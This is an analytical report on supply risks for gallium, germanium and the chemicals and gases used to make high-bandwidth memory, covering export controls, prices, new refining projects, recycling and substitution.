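The American figure is the least reliable of the three, because much of the gallium the United States uses arrives inside other products. In 2025 it imported 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers. Gallium makes up about 48% of that compound by weight, so the wafers contained roughly 53 tonnes of gallium, nearly three times the reported consumption of 19 tonnes. The two amounts can't simply be added, because reported consumption also includes gallium in wafers that American companies use. CSIS's higher estimate of up to 200 tonnes also includes magnets and LEDs.

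How much this matters depends on where the wafers come from. If Sumitomo Electric makes them in Japan or Freiberger makes them in Germany, the gallium is already counted in the Japanese or European total, and new metal from Greece or Australia would protect American buyers too. But AXT, the only wafer maker headquartered in the United States, produces everything in China, according to the Payne Institute. Its American customers would gain nothing from 50 tonnes of gallium metal in Louisiana unless somebody outside China turned it into wafers. Atlantic Alumina expects to be able to meet all American demand, according to BIC Magazine's *Atlantic Alumina announces $450M US partnership to secure alumina, gallium production*, but that applies only to the metal, not to wafers.

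Japan could do better than the United States, because it makes its own wafers. Its contract with METLEN covers up to 8 tonnes a year, and Mitsubishi could take at most 15 from Kazakhstan. To replace the 55 tonnes it buys from China, Japan would then need 32 from Wagerup, or about a third of the output. It is unclear whether Japan will get that much. Under the non-binding terms of October 2025, the governments and Alcoa would receive gallium in proportion to their stakes, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Governments Announce Support for Alcoa’s Gallium Critical Mineral Development Project*, but the partners have not published their final stakes.

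### Who will pay when the price falls?

Gallium now costs far more outside China than it did before the export controls of 2023:

| Date | Price outside China, per kilogram |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | $110–130 |
| June 2023 | $250–265 |
| December 2023 | $500–600 |
| May 2025 | $687 |
| January 2026 | $1,572 |
| September 2026 | More than $3,000 |

At $3,000, METLEN would sell its gallium for ten times what it says the metal costs to make. European manufacturers have been reluctant to sign. METLEN's chairman, Evangelos Mytilineos, told the *Financial Times* that they did not want to pay more than they would for Chinese gallium, and that the metal would go to the United States and Japan instead (Miningmx, *Europe risks missing out on gallium boom*, 2026).

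Mytilineos is a seller complaining about his customers, so he may be exaggerating. Some European companies may still be testing samples, which can take a long time for chips that go into satellites or radar. But their caution also makes sense, because a company that agrees to a fixed price for five years will lose business if China relaxes its licensing and its competitors can buy for much less. Japanese magnet makers avoided paying extra for dysprosium for the same reason.

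Japanese buyers were already outbidding Europeans for gallium stocks held in Europe in December 2023, and they have since signed deals with both METLEN and ERG. METLEN's deal with a Japanese chemical company, described in Semiconductor Today's *Greece’s METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*, made it almost certain that METLEN would sell all 50 tonnes before production starts. The plant's business is therefore probably secure, but much of its gallium will leave Europe. European chipmakers could still be short in a crisis, even though European public money helped pay for the expansion.

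The longer-term worry is that too many plants will open at once. Ian Lange, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines and a co-author of the Payne Institute's commentary, warned in AlCircle that "the market is so small it would crash." Companies that could recover gallium have told him and his co-authors the same thing.

The demand elasticity of −0.53 that the Geological Survey used for gallium gives an idea of how large the fall would be. Starting from $3,000, and assuming that China keeps its restrictions:

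| Gallium available outside China | Estimated price per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Half as much again | $1,400 |
| Twice as much | $800 |
| Three times as much | $380 |

The elasticity estimate comes from years when gallium was far cheaper, and panic buying probably accounts for part of the current price, so these numbers are only rough. They suggest that the price could fall by almost 90% before METLEN started losing money, at $300 a kilogram. Competition among new plants is therefore a smaller danger than a policy change in Beijing.

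China could change its policy quickly. Asian Metal's *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025* records that Chinese producers held about 110 tonnes of stock at the end of 2025, more than Wagerup will make in a year, and that Chinese exports had already grown by 21% that year. If Beijing let its companies sell freely, the price outside China could return to the $250 of June 2023, below METLEN's present cost. Buyers would get cheap gallium, but the new plants would struggle, and China would regain its leverage only after those plants had closed.

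The same problem nearly put Lynas out of business, but it is much smaller for gallium, because the plants are cheap and Japan, the United States and Australia own part of the biggest one, at Wagerup. The Payne Institute recommends grants or low-interest loans for construction, combined with guaranteed purchases or a price floor. It thinks tax credits would do little, because a company that may have no customers won't build a plant to save a little tax. A state shareholder might accept losses when prices are low, as JOGMEC did, but the governments' announcements don't mention a price floor for Wagerup.

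*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) argues that China's controls on gallium and germanium caused large price swings but failed to give it sustained leverage over the United States. The projects support part of this argument, since the controls pushed prices up and new plants followed within three or four years. But high prices were not the only cause. All three of the larger funded projects have public money, and investors relying only on the market price would have had to bet that China would keep its restrictions.

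### Scrap and substitutes

Recycling already supplies more gallium outside China than new production does. Making a wafer wastes much of the crystal, and refiners recover the gallium from the offcuts and sludge. World capacity to recover high-purity gallium from scrap is about 280 tonnes a year. Japanese refiners get about 40% of their raw material from scrap, according to CSIS, and buy the rest from China. This agrees with Yomiuri's figures, which show that Japan used 70 tonnes more than it imported.

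At a 42% recovery rate, each tonne of imported gallium supports about 1.7 tonnes of use in Japan. If imports stopped, scrap would keep factories going only for a while, because 100 tonnes of gallium would yield 42 tonnes after one round of recycling, 18 after the second and 7 after the third. Japan's magnet makers face the same limit when they recycle their grinding sludge.

Recyclers recover no gallium from discarded products because each phone or LED contains only a trace, and nobody has found a way to collect it profitably. The Australian company MTM Critical Metals planned to start extracting gallium from industrial scrap at a plant in Texas in early 2026 and was negotiating a minimum price with Indium Corporation. In November 2025 the US government granted an American company $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste.

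Some users can do without gallium. Silicon chips compete with gallium arsenide in the amplifiers of mid-range 3G phones, and silicon is the main alternative in solar cells. China's solar industry has recently moved away from technologies that need gallium, which helped lower the gallium price inside China. Schnebele sees no effective substitute for gallium in many military uses, such as radar.

Power supplies and short-range lasers, the main uses of gallium in AI data centres, fall between these cases because the alternatives work less well or need indium. Manufacturers of one type of fast transistor are already replacing gallium arsenide with silicon-germanium. This reduces their need for gallium but requires germanium, which also comes mostly from China.

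## How far and how soon can germanium come from elsewhere?

Germanium, like gallium, is a by-product metal, but most of it is a by-product of zinc rather than aluminium. Refiners in Belgium, Canada and Germany kept operating while the gallium plants outside China closed, so buyers start from a better position than they do with gallium. Even so, the European price of germanium metal doubled in 2025, and most new projects have not announced how much they will make.

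### From residue or ash to germane

Germanium almost never forms its own ore. 金融界's *国盛证券：出口管制筑牢锗供给壁垒 AI+航天打开需求增量* (2026), a summary of a Chinese broker's research, describes two sources. In zinc ores, germanium atoms replace a few zinc atoms in the crystal. In some beds of lignite, a soft brown coal, germanium binds to the organic matter. China has both, mainly in Yunnan and Inner Mongolia.

A zinc smelter roasts its ore and dissolves it in sulphuric acid. Germanium interferes with the later step in which an electric current deposits the zinc, so the smelter has to remove it anyway, and it ends up in a residue with iron and other metals. When lignite producers burn the coal, the germanium leaves as vapour and settles on the fine ash that the filters catch.

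Refiners then treat the residue or ash with strong hydrochloric acid to turn the germanium into germanium tetrachloride, a liquid that boils at about 83°C. They distil it to leave most impurities behind. Fibre makers use the purified tetrachloride directly. For other customers, refiners add water to make germanium dioxide, then heat the dioxide in hydrogen to make metal. For the purest metal, they move a narrow molten band along a solid bar, and the band carries impurities to one end.

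Chipmakers need germane, a gas made of germanium and hydrogen. Gas companies make it by reacting a germanium compound with a hydrogen-rich chemical, then purify the gas. Germane is toxic and flammable, so making it requires a specialised plant. More zinc residue from Tennessee or Canada would help a chipmaker only if a refiner and a gas company outside China could turn it into germane.

### Who makes it, and why the price rose

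Tolcin lists six countries that process or recycle germanium commercially: China, the United States, Belgium, Canada, Germany and Russia. He gives no world total because most producers don't publish their output. Belgium supplied 57% of American germanium dioxide imports from 2021 to 2024, Canada 37% and Japan 3%, although Japan is not on Tolcin's list. Russia also buys from China, and took 28% of Chinese germanium metal exports in 2025, more than any other country.

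Most estimates put China's share of germanium output between 60% and 70%, compared with 99% for primary gallium. Zinc smelters around the world have to remove germanium whether or not they sell it, but it still cost $1,187 a kilogram in 2021. The price of gallium had fallen to a tenth of that when the German plant closed. Germanium's higher price probably helped the Belgian and Canadian refiners survive.

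Germanium's price nevertheless rose faster than gallium's in 2025. The average European price of germanium metal rose 106%, while American importers paid about 30% more for gallium.

| Year | Germanium metal in Europe, per kilogram | Germanium dioxide in Europe, per kilogram | China's metal exports, January to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,392 | $883 | 36.7 tonnes |
| 2024 | $1,991 | $1,281 | 18.8 tonnes |
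| 2025 | $4,100 | $2,500 | 7.5 tonnes |

Exports explain much of the difference. China's gallium exports rose 21% in 2025, but its germanium metal exports fell 60% in the first nine months of the year. Gallium's price rise has since overtaken germanium's.

The Geological Survey's 2024 model predicted that the price of germanium would rise by only 26% if Chinese exports stopped completely. In 2025, exports were about 70% below their 2022 level, and the price had more than tripled. The model assumed that buyers outside China could draw on their stocks for a year, but they can use those stocks only once.

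Germanium is now expensive inside China too. 东方财富网's *涨价超100% 这一战略金属大爆发 A股公司稀缺（名单）* (2026) gives a Chinese price of 29,500 yuan a kilogram on 17 November 2026 (about $4,200 at seven yuan to the dollar), up 117% from the end of 2025. According to 中财网's *锗出口管制+AI航天爆发 双轮驱动价格中枢上移* (2026), Chinese zinc smelters have cut output because the fee they earn for processing ore has fallen to a record low. Lower zinc output also reduces the supply of germanium.

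The high Chinese price of germanium helps anyone building a plant elsewhere. Beijing could push down the price of gallium by running its idle plants, but it would have a harder time doing the same with germanium, because China's own factories are short of it.

However, the shortage may be smaller than suggested by Chinese brokers, who are also recommending shares in germanium producers. 金融界 quotes SMM estimates that put world primary output in 2026 at 190 to 210 tonnes and demand at 230 to 250, a gap of 40 to 50 tonnes. But this comparison counts only newly extracted metal as supply. If recycling supplies 30% of all germanium, the top of the range that Valverde-Carbonell reports, it would add more than 80 tonnes and close the gap.

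### The projects

| Project | Source of the germanium | Tonnage | Public support | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Hill, Congo (STL and Umicore) | Old slag heap | 4–5 tonnes in 2025; capacity about 30 a year | Belgian state guarantee | Shipping since late 2024; no date for full output |
| Trail, Canada (Teck) | Zinc ore | Could double; no figure announced | Up to C$400 million | Perhaps 2028 |
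| Clarksville, Tennessee (Korea Zinc, formerly Nyrstar) | Waste ponds, then ore | No figure announced | US chip subsidies, among others | Completion planned for 2029 |
| Onsan, South Korea (Korea Zinc) | Smelter residues | No figure announced | None announced | Under construction |

The Congolese project is the only one already adding to germanium supply. STL, a subsidiary of the state miner Gécamines, reprocesses a heap of 10 million tonnes of slag left by a century of mining in Lubumbashi. Umicore, a Belgian refiner, provides technical help and has exclusive access to the germanium, which it refines in Belgium. Because the germanium comes from existing slag, producing it doesn't require mining more zinc.

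STL's plant produced only about 15% of its capacity in 2025, and that capacity is uncertain. Project Blue's *Gécamines prepares to ship first germanium concentrates from the DRC to Belgium* points out that STL's website suggested it could meet 30% of world needs, or about 50 tonnes in 2023, while Gécamines was aiming for 30 tonnes.

Semafor's *Belgium backs major germanium plant in DR Congo* reports that the Belgian government has approved a guarantee so that Umicore can prepay for deliveries. As in JOGMEC's arrangement with Lynas, the state takes on part of a private buyer's risk. Umicore and STL are still negotiating the terms.

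Teck, a Canadian mining company, already recovers germanium at its Trail smelter in British Columbia, partly from Alaskan zinc ore. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with the federal government that could double Trail's germanium capacity, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Canada announces first agreement under new Canada Critical Minerals Accelerator* (2026). A government fund may provide up to C$400 million of the investment, which could total C$850 million and also covers antimony and perhaps gallium. The two sides still have to sign final contracts. Pitts, writing in the trade publication Skillings, gives the only published dates and expects construction in 2027 and the first new output in 2028.

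To double its germanium output, Teck will need to double capacity and either get ore that contains more germanium or recover more from the ore it has. But Trail already has a smelter, a refinery and customers, so expanding it should take less time than building a new site.

One of those sites, Clarksville in Tennessee, has a zinc smelter that made a germanium concentrate for export until its mines suspended work in November 2023, three months after China introduced licences. The smelter's owner at the time, the metals company Nyrstar, had planned a germanium and gallium plant there, but the plan had already stalled. Korea Zinc has now bought the smelter and two mines, and plans to spend $7.43 billion on a replacement smelter that will make 13 metals, according to S&P Global's *Korea Zinc launches Crucible Zinc to build US critical metals smelter* (2026).

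Five ponds at the site hold about 620,000 tonnes of old smelter waste containing germanium. *Korea Zinc says US smelter’s waste pile has $3 billion in metal* (Longley and Lorinc, 2026) reports that Yun Choi, Korea Zinc's chief executive, expects to need six or seven years to process it. That is 90,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, less than a tenth of the 1.1 million tonnes of raw material Korea Zinc plans to feed the smelter annually. In January 2026 Choi had not yet secured ore from other companies.

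Korea Zinc plans to begin construction in 2027 and finish in 2029, starting with zinc, lead and copper. The rarer metals come later, so germanium seems unlikely before 2030. The company is also building a dedicated germanium plant at Onsan, its main refinery in South Korea, according to *How Korea Zinc's Onsan refinery is powering US critical minerals ambitions* (Lee, 2026). That plant may well produce germanium first, because Onsan already recovers metals from smelting residues.

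None of these projects uses coal ash. Few lignite beds contain enough germanium to be worth treating, and China already works its own.

Like gallium plants, these projects depend on a host plant that can close, usually a zinc smelter. The Northern Miner's *Nyrstar halts Dutch zinc smelter over energy costs* (2026) reports that Nyrstar planned to stop its Budel smelter in the Netherlands on 30 November 2026 because of energy costs. At $4,100 a kilogram, ten tonnes of germanium bring in $41 million, while a large smelter's power bill can run to several times that.

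### Why recycling works better than for magnets

Umicore obtains more than half of its germanium from scrap, according to its account of its European projects. The scrap comes from makers of optical fibre, solar cells and infrared optics. Japan, by contrast, still recovers few rare earths from discarded products.

Germanium scrap is easier to collect than magnet scrap. A lens maker grinds away much of a block of nearly pure germanium, and the shavings are all in one workshop. Fibre factories and solar wafer makers also produce concentrated waste. Refiners can distil germanium out of this scrap in much the same way as from zinc residue, so they avoid the costly separation that magnet recyclers face. The scrap is also worth far more, because germanium costs about 40 times as much per kilogram as NdPr.

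Some old products are also worth recycling for their germanium. Tolcin reports that American recyclers recover it from the lenses and windows of decommissioned military equipment. These are large pieces of metal with a single owner, the military, which decides when to scrap them. Germanium is much harder to recover from fibre that is already underground, because each kilometre contains so little.

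Most recycled germanium still comes from factory scrap, so the recycled supply shrinks when fresh supply does, as with magnets and gallium. If recycling provides 30% of the total, each tonne of fresh germanium supports about 1.4 tonnes of use. Umicore is trying to get more out of each tonne through two projects that the European Union has designated as strategic. One would recover more germanium from existing and new kinds of waste, and the other would use less germanium to make each solar wafer.

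### Which uses could give way?

By the earlier estimate of 65 kilograms per million, 20 million advanced chip wafers would need 1.3 tonnes of germanium, less than 1% of the world's primary output. Almost any other use could free that much:

| Use | What could replace germanium | How easily it could give way |
|---|---|---|
| Catalysts for making plastics | Antimony or titanium | Easily |
| Civilian infrared cameras | Chalcogenide glass, though some types contain germanium | Fairly easily, after redesign |
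| Satellite solar cells | Silicon cells, which are heavier for the same power | With difficulty |
| Optical fibre | Pure silica cores with fluorine in the outer glass, as in some undersea cables | Slowly, and at a higher price |
| Military infrared optics | Chalcogenide glass in some equipment | Technically possible, politically unlikely |

Fibre uses the most germanium but may be a poor place to save it. Data centres need fibre as well as chips. A leading producer told reporters in 每经网's *稀有“味精” 供需错配加剧，锗价半年涨逾八成* (2026) that germanium makes up very little of the raw material cost of the glass rods that manufacturers draw into fibre. Fibre makers can therefore keep buying at prices that would drive camera makers to other materials.

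Military buyers can do the same, and their demand is growing. McKay (2026), in *How little known germanium became crucial to warfare*, cites a bank's estimate that Ukraine will deploy 15 million drones in 2026, ten times as many as in 2024. If one in ten carried a thermal camera with a 10-gram germanium lens, the lenses alone would use 15 tonnes of germanium. The United States has also begun stockpiling materials for such weapons.

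Chipmakers can outbid almost everyone else for germanium, so they would mostly get what they need without anyone ranking the uses. They would run short only if the metal were not for sale, for example because a government had reserved it for weapons or a refiner had promised its whole output to other customers.

Umicore and Teck decide whom to supply under their contracts, but governments are gaining influence over those decisions. Ottawa may negotiate rights to part of Trail's future output, though its announcement emphasises defence and energy and does not mention chips. Japan could release germanium from its state reserve, if the reserve contains any. In each case, officials would have to set aside a small quantity for producers of germane gas in advance, because a producer that runs out can't use stockpiled lenses or fibre.

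Gas companies could also protect themselves by stockpiling germanium. Five years' supply for 20 million wafers a year is 6.5 tonnes, which would cost about $27 million at the 2025 average price. That is nearly as much metal as China exported in the first nine months of 2025, so the companies would have to buy it gradually.

### How much could buyers replace, and when?

Buyers outside China need to replace 35 tonnes of germanium a year, which was China's net exports in 2022, the last full year before the controls. Congo's 2025 output covers about 13% of that. If STL reaches half its capacity by the end of 2028, it will supply 15 tonnes, a little over 40%, and new output from Trail could raise the share to about half. By 2030, Congo at full capacity, Trail and the two Korea Zinc plants could together replace all 35 tonnes, but only if most of them keep to plans that still lack contracts, ore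 or published tonnages.

Growing demand could absorb the new supply. 每经网 reports forecasts that demand for fibre-grade germanium will grow 15% to 20% a year. Three years of 15% growth from about 70 tonnes would add 36 tonnes, as much as China used to export. Some of that growth will be in Chinese factories that use Chinese germanium, but the price outside China could easily stay high until 2030.

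The 35 tonnes also exclude the germanium in the fibre, lenses and wafers that China sells abroad. China's entire output is probably 120 to 140 tonnes a year, and the announced projects fall far short of replacing that this decade. Chipmakers need far less than China produces. Congo's output in 2025 was already more than three times what 20 million advanced wafers would require.

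## Who has leverage over the materials in high-bandwidth memory?

China supplies most of the world's gallium and germanium, but Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals used to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make almost all HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They buy purified chemicals, often from Japanese and Korean firms, which often start from Chinese raw materials. Losing access to either the raw materials or the purified chemicals could stop a memory factory. South Korea faced a possible cut-off of purified chemicals in 2019, when Japan tightened its export rules for three that Korean factories needed.

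### From memory wafer to stack

An HBM stack has up to 16 thin memory chips on top of a base chip, which exchanges data with the processor. Ordinary memory chips take about 700 manufacturing steps and HBM adds about 19, according to *HBM*, an article by the American equipment maker Applied Materials.

Most of the 700 steps belong to a short cycle that the factory repeats many times. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and projects a circuit pattern onto it. It then washes away part of the resist, etches the exposed material, deposits a new film and polishes the surface flat. Hydrogen fluoride, as a liquid or a gas, removes silicon oxide and cleans the wafer. Tungsten hexafluoride gas deposits a tungsten film that carries current inside the chip. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and manufacturers line the capacitors with oxides of zirconium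 or hafnium, which hold more charge in the same space than silicon oxide does. Some polishing liquids, or slurries, contain fine cerium oxide particles.

SK hynix explains that the extra HBM steps begin after the transistors are in place but before the main wiring. The factory uses a plasma to etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon, while helium flowing behind the wafer carries the heat away. It then lines each hole with an insulator and a thin metal barrier, fills it with copper and polishes off the excess. The newest generation, HBM4, has more than 20,000 of these vertical connections, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

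Next the factory adds solder bumps to the front of the wafer, glues that side to a carrier wafer with a temporary adhesive, and grinds down the back. SK hynix thins its wafers from a standard thickness of about 775 micrometres to 30. A wafer that thin would warp without the carrier. The factory then adds bumps to the back, removes the carrier, cuts the wafer into chips and stacks them.

The manufacturers bond the stack in different ways. SK hynix melts the solder between all the layers at once, then fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens, known as moulded underfill (Hsu, 2025, *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*). Samsung and Micron put a film between the chips and press each layer on with heat, which takes longer.

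| Material | Use in HBM | Leading suppliers | Main raw material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Printing patterns | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Petrochemicals |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning | Stella Chemifa, Morita (Japan); Soulbrain, SK Specialty (South Korea) | Fluorspar, mostly from China |
| Zirconium and hafnium compounds | Lining capacitors | Adeka (Japan), among others | Zircon sand from Australia and South Africa, much of it processed in China |
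| Tungsten hexafluoride | Wiring | SK Specialty, Foosung (South Korea); Kanto Denka, Central Glass (Japan); CSSC Sci-Tech (China) | Tungsten, over 80% from China |
| Cerium slurry | Polishing | Resonac (Japan), KC Tech (South Korea) | Cerium, mostly from China |
| Temporary adhesive | Holding the wafer during grinding | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan), Brewer Science (United States) | Petrochemicals |
| Underfill and bonding film | Filling the gaps between chips | Namics, Resonac (Japan); Henkel (Germany) | Epoxy resin and silica powder |
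| Moulding compound | Encasing the stack | JSR, Asahi Kasei (Japan) | Epoxy resin and silica powder |
| Helium | Cooling the wafer during etching | Producers in the United States and Qatar | Natural gas |

Japanese companies are strongest in the finished chemicals, but they don't control the raw materials. METI (2024) listed fluorspar, helium, yellow phosphorus and the rare gases neon, krypton and xenon as chip materials for which Japan depends too heavily on foreign supply, and noted that some supplies had already been interrupted.

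Some Chinese raw materials give Beijing more leverage than others. Cerium gives it little because the market is already oversupplied. Hafnium is mainly a byproduct of purifying zirconium for nuclear reactors, and French and American companies are among the largest producers. China has disrupted chipmaking chemicals most clearly through tungsten.

### Why chipmakers avoid changing a chemical

The chip industry measures purity in nines. Hydrogen fluoride at "five nines" is 99.999% pure, so it contains at most ten parts per million of impurities. At twelve nines, the limit is one part per trillion, ten million times lower.

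A chemical company can replace Chinese fluorspar with fluorspar from Mexico, Mongolia or South Africa without much trouble, because its own refining removes most of the differences. Replacing hydrogen fluoride is harder for a memory factory, because the chemical goes straight onto the wafer and no later step removes its impurities. Two products with the same stated purity can contain different trace impurities, and engineers have adjusted hundreds of other steps around the product they already use.

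The factory therefore has to qualify a new chemical before adopting it. Engineers test samples, process whole wafers, and compare how many chips work and how long they last. A wafer spends months in the factory, so one failed trial can delay adoption by months. Trials also take up production lines that could be making chips to sell.

How long this takes depends on the chemical and on how badly the customer wants it:

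- For tungsten hexafluoride, building new capacity and qualifying it usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026).
- Korean substitutes for the Japanese materials in HBM can take years to qualify, even after a company has developed them, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025). Japanese suppliers have 20 to 30 years of data and customer trust behind them.
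- One Korean supplier rushed its product through in about a year after an urgent request from Samsung in July 2019, as Kim, Park and Moon, in *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization*, report.

Before 2019, Korean chipmakers had little urgency about replacing Japanese materials. They had known about the supply risk since at least the 2011 earthquake, which disrupted Japanese suppliers, according to a 2023 Mizuho Bank analysis. But importing was the cheapest option, and they didn't want to stop a working production line to test a replacement. Japanese suppliers also resisted requests to manufacture in South Korea because they feared losing their technology.

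### What South Korea replaced after 2019

On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced tighter rules for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a display film that HBM doesn't need. Exporters had been able to cover many shipments with one licence, but from 4 July they had to apply for each contract separately and say who would use the material. According to *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024), METI said it had found "inappropriate cases" in how South Korea handled the goods, while news media mostly saw the move as retaliation for 2018 court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

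The Korean trade association's figures, reported in Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, show a large change for only one of the three:

| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2019 | 2022 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% | Korean companies replaced most of the liquid |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | Some purchases moved to Japanese-owned production abroad |
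| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | Korean companies built some capacity |

The 2019 figures include six months of the controls. In the first five months of that year, Japan supplied 44% of hydrogen fluoride imports, according to DHL. SemiMedia's *Samsung & SK Hynix import semiconductor raw materials from China* (2019) reports that nearly all of the high-purity grade came from Japan, so the 44% share understates the dependence.

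**Hydrogen fluoride.** Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's sales of the controlled chemicals to South Korea with its sales of them to other countries and its sales of similar products. They estimate that hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the quarter after Japan announced the controls. Tonnage fell even further than value, according to the 2023 version of their paper. Their estimates imply that the remaining shipments in late 2019 cost about 100 times as much per kilogram as in 2017. Those shipments were probably the specialised gas, because Japan held up licences for the liquid. Morita Chemical, one of the two leading Japanese producers, waited about six months for its approval, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*.

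South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, because more came from Taiwan and the United States. Some of the US supply may have originally come from Japan, since Japan's exports to the United States nearly doubled.

Korean producers quickly began replacing Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Soulbrain could mass-produce the liquid at twelve-nines purity (99.9999999999%) by January 2020, six months after Japan announced its export controls. SK Materials, now SK Specialty, began making five-nines gas that June, and Samsung started using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production in September. By 2022, South Korea was importing 91% less Japanese hydrogen fluoride by weight than in 2018. However, SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that Japan still dominates supply of the gas that the most advanced chips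 require.

Japan's photoresist exports barely fell, because the new rule covered only resist for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. EUV resist made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. But in the same quarter, the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold, almost entirely because the price per kilogram rose. Belgian resist had cost about $5.50 a kilogram in 2018, while EUV resist costs $3,500 to $4,400. Samsung had begun buying from a Belgian plant owned jointly by Japan's JSR and the research institute imec.

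In 2021 Tokyo Ohka Kogyo also began making EUV resist in South Korea. The American company DuPont had announced a Korean plant the year before, but Mizuho Bank found that Japanese companies were still the only suppliers of EUV resist. In 2025 Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu held 97% of the market.

JSR's Japanese-owned plant in Belgium protects Samsung from Japanese export licensing, which was the danger in 2019, but Samsung is still exposed if JSR has an accident, runs short or prefers another customer. Trade statistics don't show this dependence on Japanese companies, because they count photoresist from the JSR plant as Belgian and photoresist from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's Korean plant as domestic.

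The rerouting was not very expensive. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, told Asia Economy that South Korea had paid 110 or 120 won for what could have cost 100. The government also promised a much larger sum, 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion) over seven years, to develop Korean materials and equipment, but that money covers 100 products, not just these three.

It is unclear how much the controls hurt Korean chip production. Korean chip exports fell in the last quarter of 2019, but the memory market was in a slump, and Makioka and Zhang treat the evidence as inconclusive. They also found that South Korea's imports of Dutch chipmaking machines nearly stopped for a quarter, perhaps because factories lacked the chemicals to run them. But these machines cost about $17 million each on average, so a few late deliveries could also explain the drop.

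Japanese suppliers did lose business. Four large Japanese producers with Korean subsidiaries saw their sales at home fall by 7.9% on average in 2020, while sales at the subsidiaries rose by 21.2%. Four companies are too few to prove that the controls were the cause. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, ten days after Seoul announced that a Korean foundation would pay the plaintiffs. That plan was close to what Tokyo wanted, but the new Korean president had campaigned on better relations with Japan, so the controls probably contributed little to it.

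South Korea took about a year to replace Japanese liquid hydrogen fluoride, while Lynas took seven to become a self-supporting rare earth supplier. Korean companies already made chemicals for the chip industry, had plenty of raw material, and had customers nearby who were afraid of losing supply. China supplied 63% of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports in 2018, presumably ordinary grades since the pure ones came from Japan, and imports from China kept growing. South Korea removed most of Japan's leverage over the acid but remained exposed to China, which mines more fluorspar, the mineral used to make it, than any other country.

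The Korean producers also kept their customers after the crisis, which few of Japan's rare earth projects managed. Mizuho Bank expected Samsung and SK hynix to stay with Korean hydrogen fluoride even after Japan lifted the controls, because they dislike changing a material that works. Switching back would also require a chipmaker to pay for another round of qualification tests, a cost that kept the Korean producers out before 2019 and now protects them. A magnet maker, by contrast, can go back to Chinese dysprosium as soon as it is cheaper.

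### Neon and helium

The lasers that print most chip patterns run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian companies purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used. The war stopped them, and prices soared. South Korea responded by finding other suppliers and producing its own neon, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Neon is part of the air, so a large steelworks that already separates oxygen from air can extract it with extra equipment. By October 2022, SK hynix was buying about 40% of its neon from Korean producers.

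Helium is harder to replace, because producers extract it from natural gas, and only some gas fields contain enough. On 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, attacks forced QatarEnergy to stop producing liquefied natural gas, which also halted about 30% of the world's helium production, according to Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026). South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar the year before, The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* reports. Taiwan's share from Qatar was nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Taiwan matters to HBM because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes the base chips for SK hynix's HBM4. TSMC also makes most AI processors.

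Helium spot prices rose 40% to 100% within weeks, but the chip factories kept running. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* credits varied suppliers, underground storage and stocks at the factories. Samsung and SK hynix probably held several months' worth of helium when the war began, according to Fortune (2026), and they soon signed long-term supply agreements. In a shortage, gas companies also ration helium by importance, and chipmakers are among the first they supply.

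Recycling helped as well. TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. At that rate, a factory buys only 10% to 20% of the helium it uses, so a tank holding the amount it uses in a month lasts five to ten months. Helium can be reused this way because, unlike the rare earths in a magnet, it never becomes part of the product.

About 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). The United States has become the largest source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July to protect its own users. Asian chipmakers have therefore replaced a heavy dependence on Qatar with a growing one on Washington, which added helium to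 its list of critical materials in October. This shift may last for years, because Qatar's next helium plant, which was due in 2027, is at the same industrial site as the damaged ones.

The helium shortage affected all buyers, and chipmakers could outbid party balloon makers. Paying more helped Japan much less with yttrium, which China was deliberately withholding.

### Tungsten

Chinese controls have reached the memory industry most directly through tungsten. China controls more than 80% of the world's tungsten supply, and it sent Japan no tungsten powder for months in 2026. Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, make tungsten hexafluoride from that powder. According to Global Semi Research, an industry newsletter, they lost their main raw material almost overnight.

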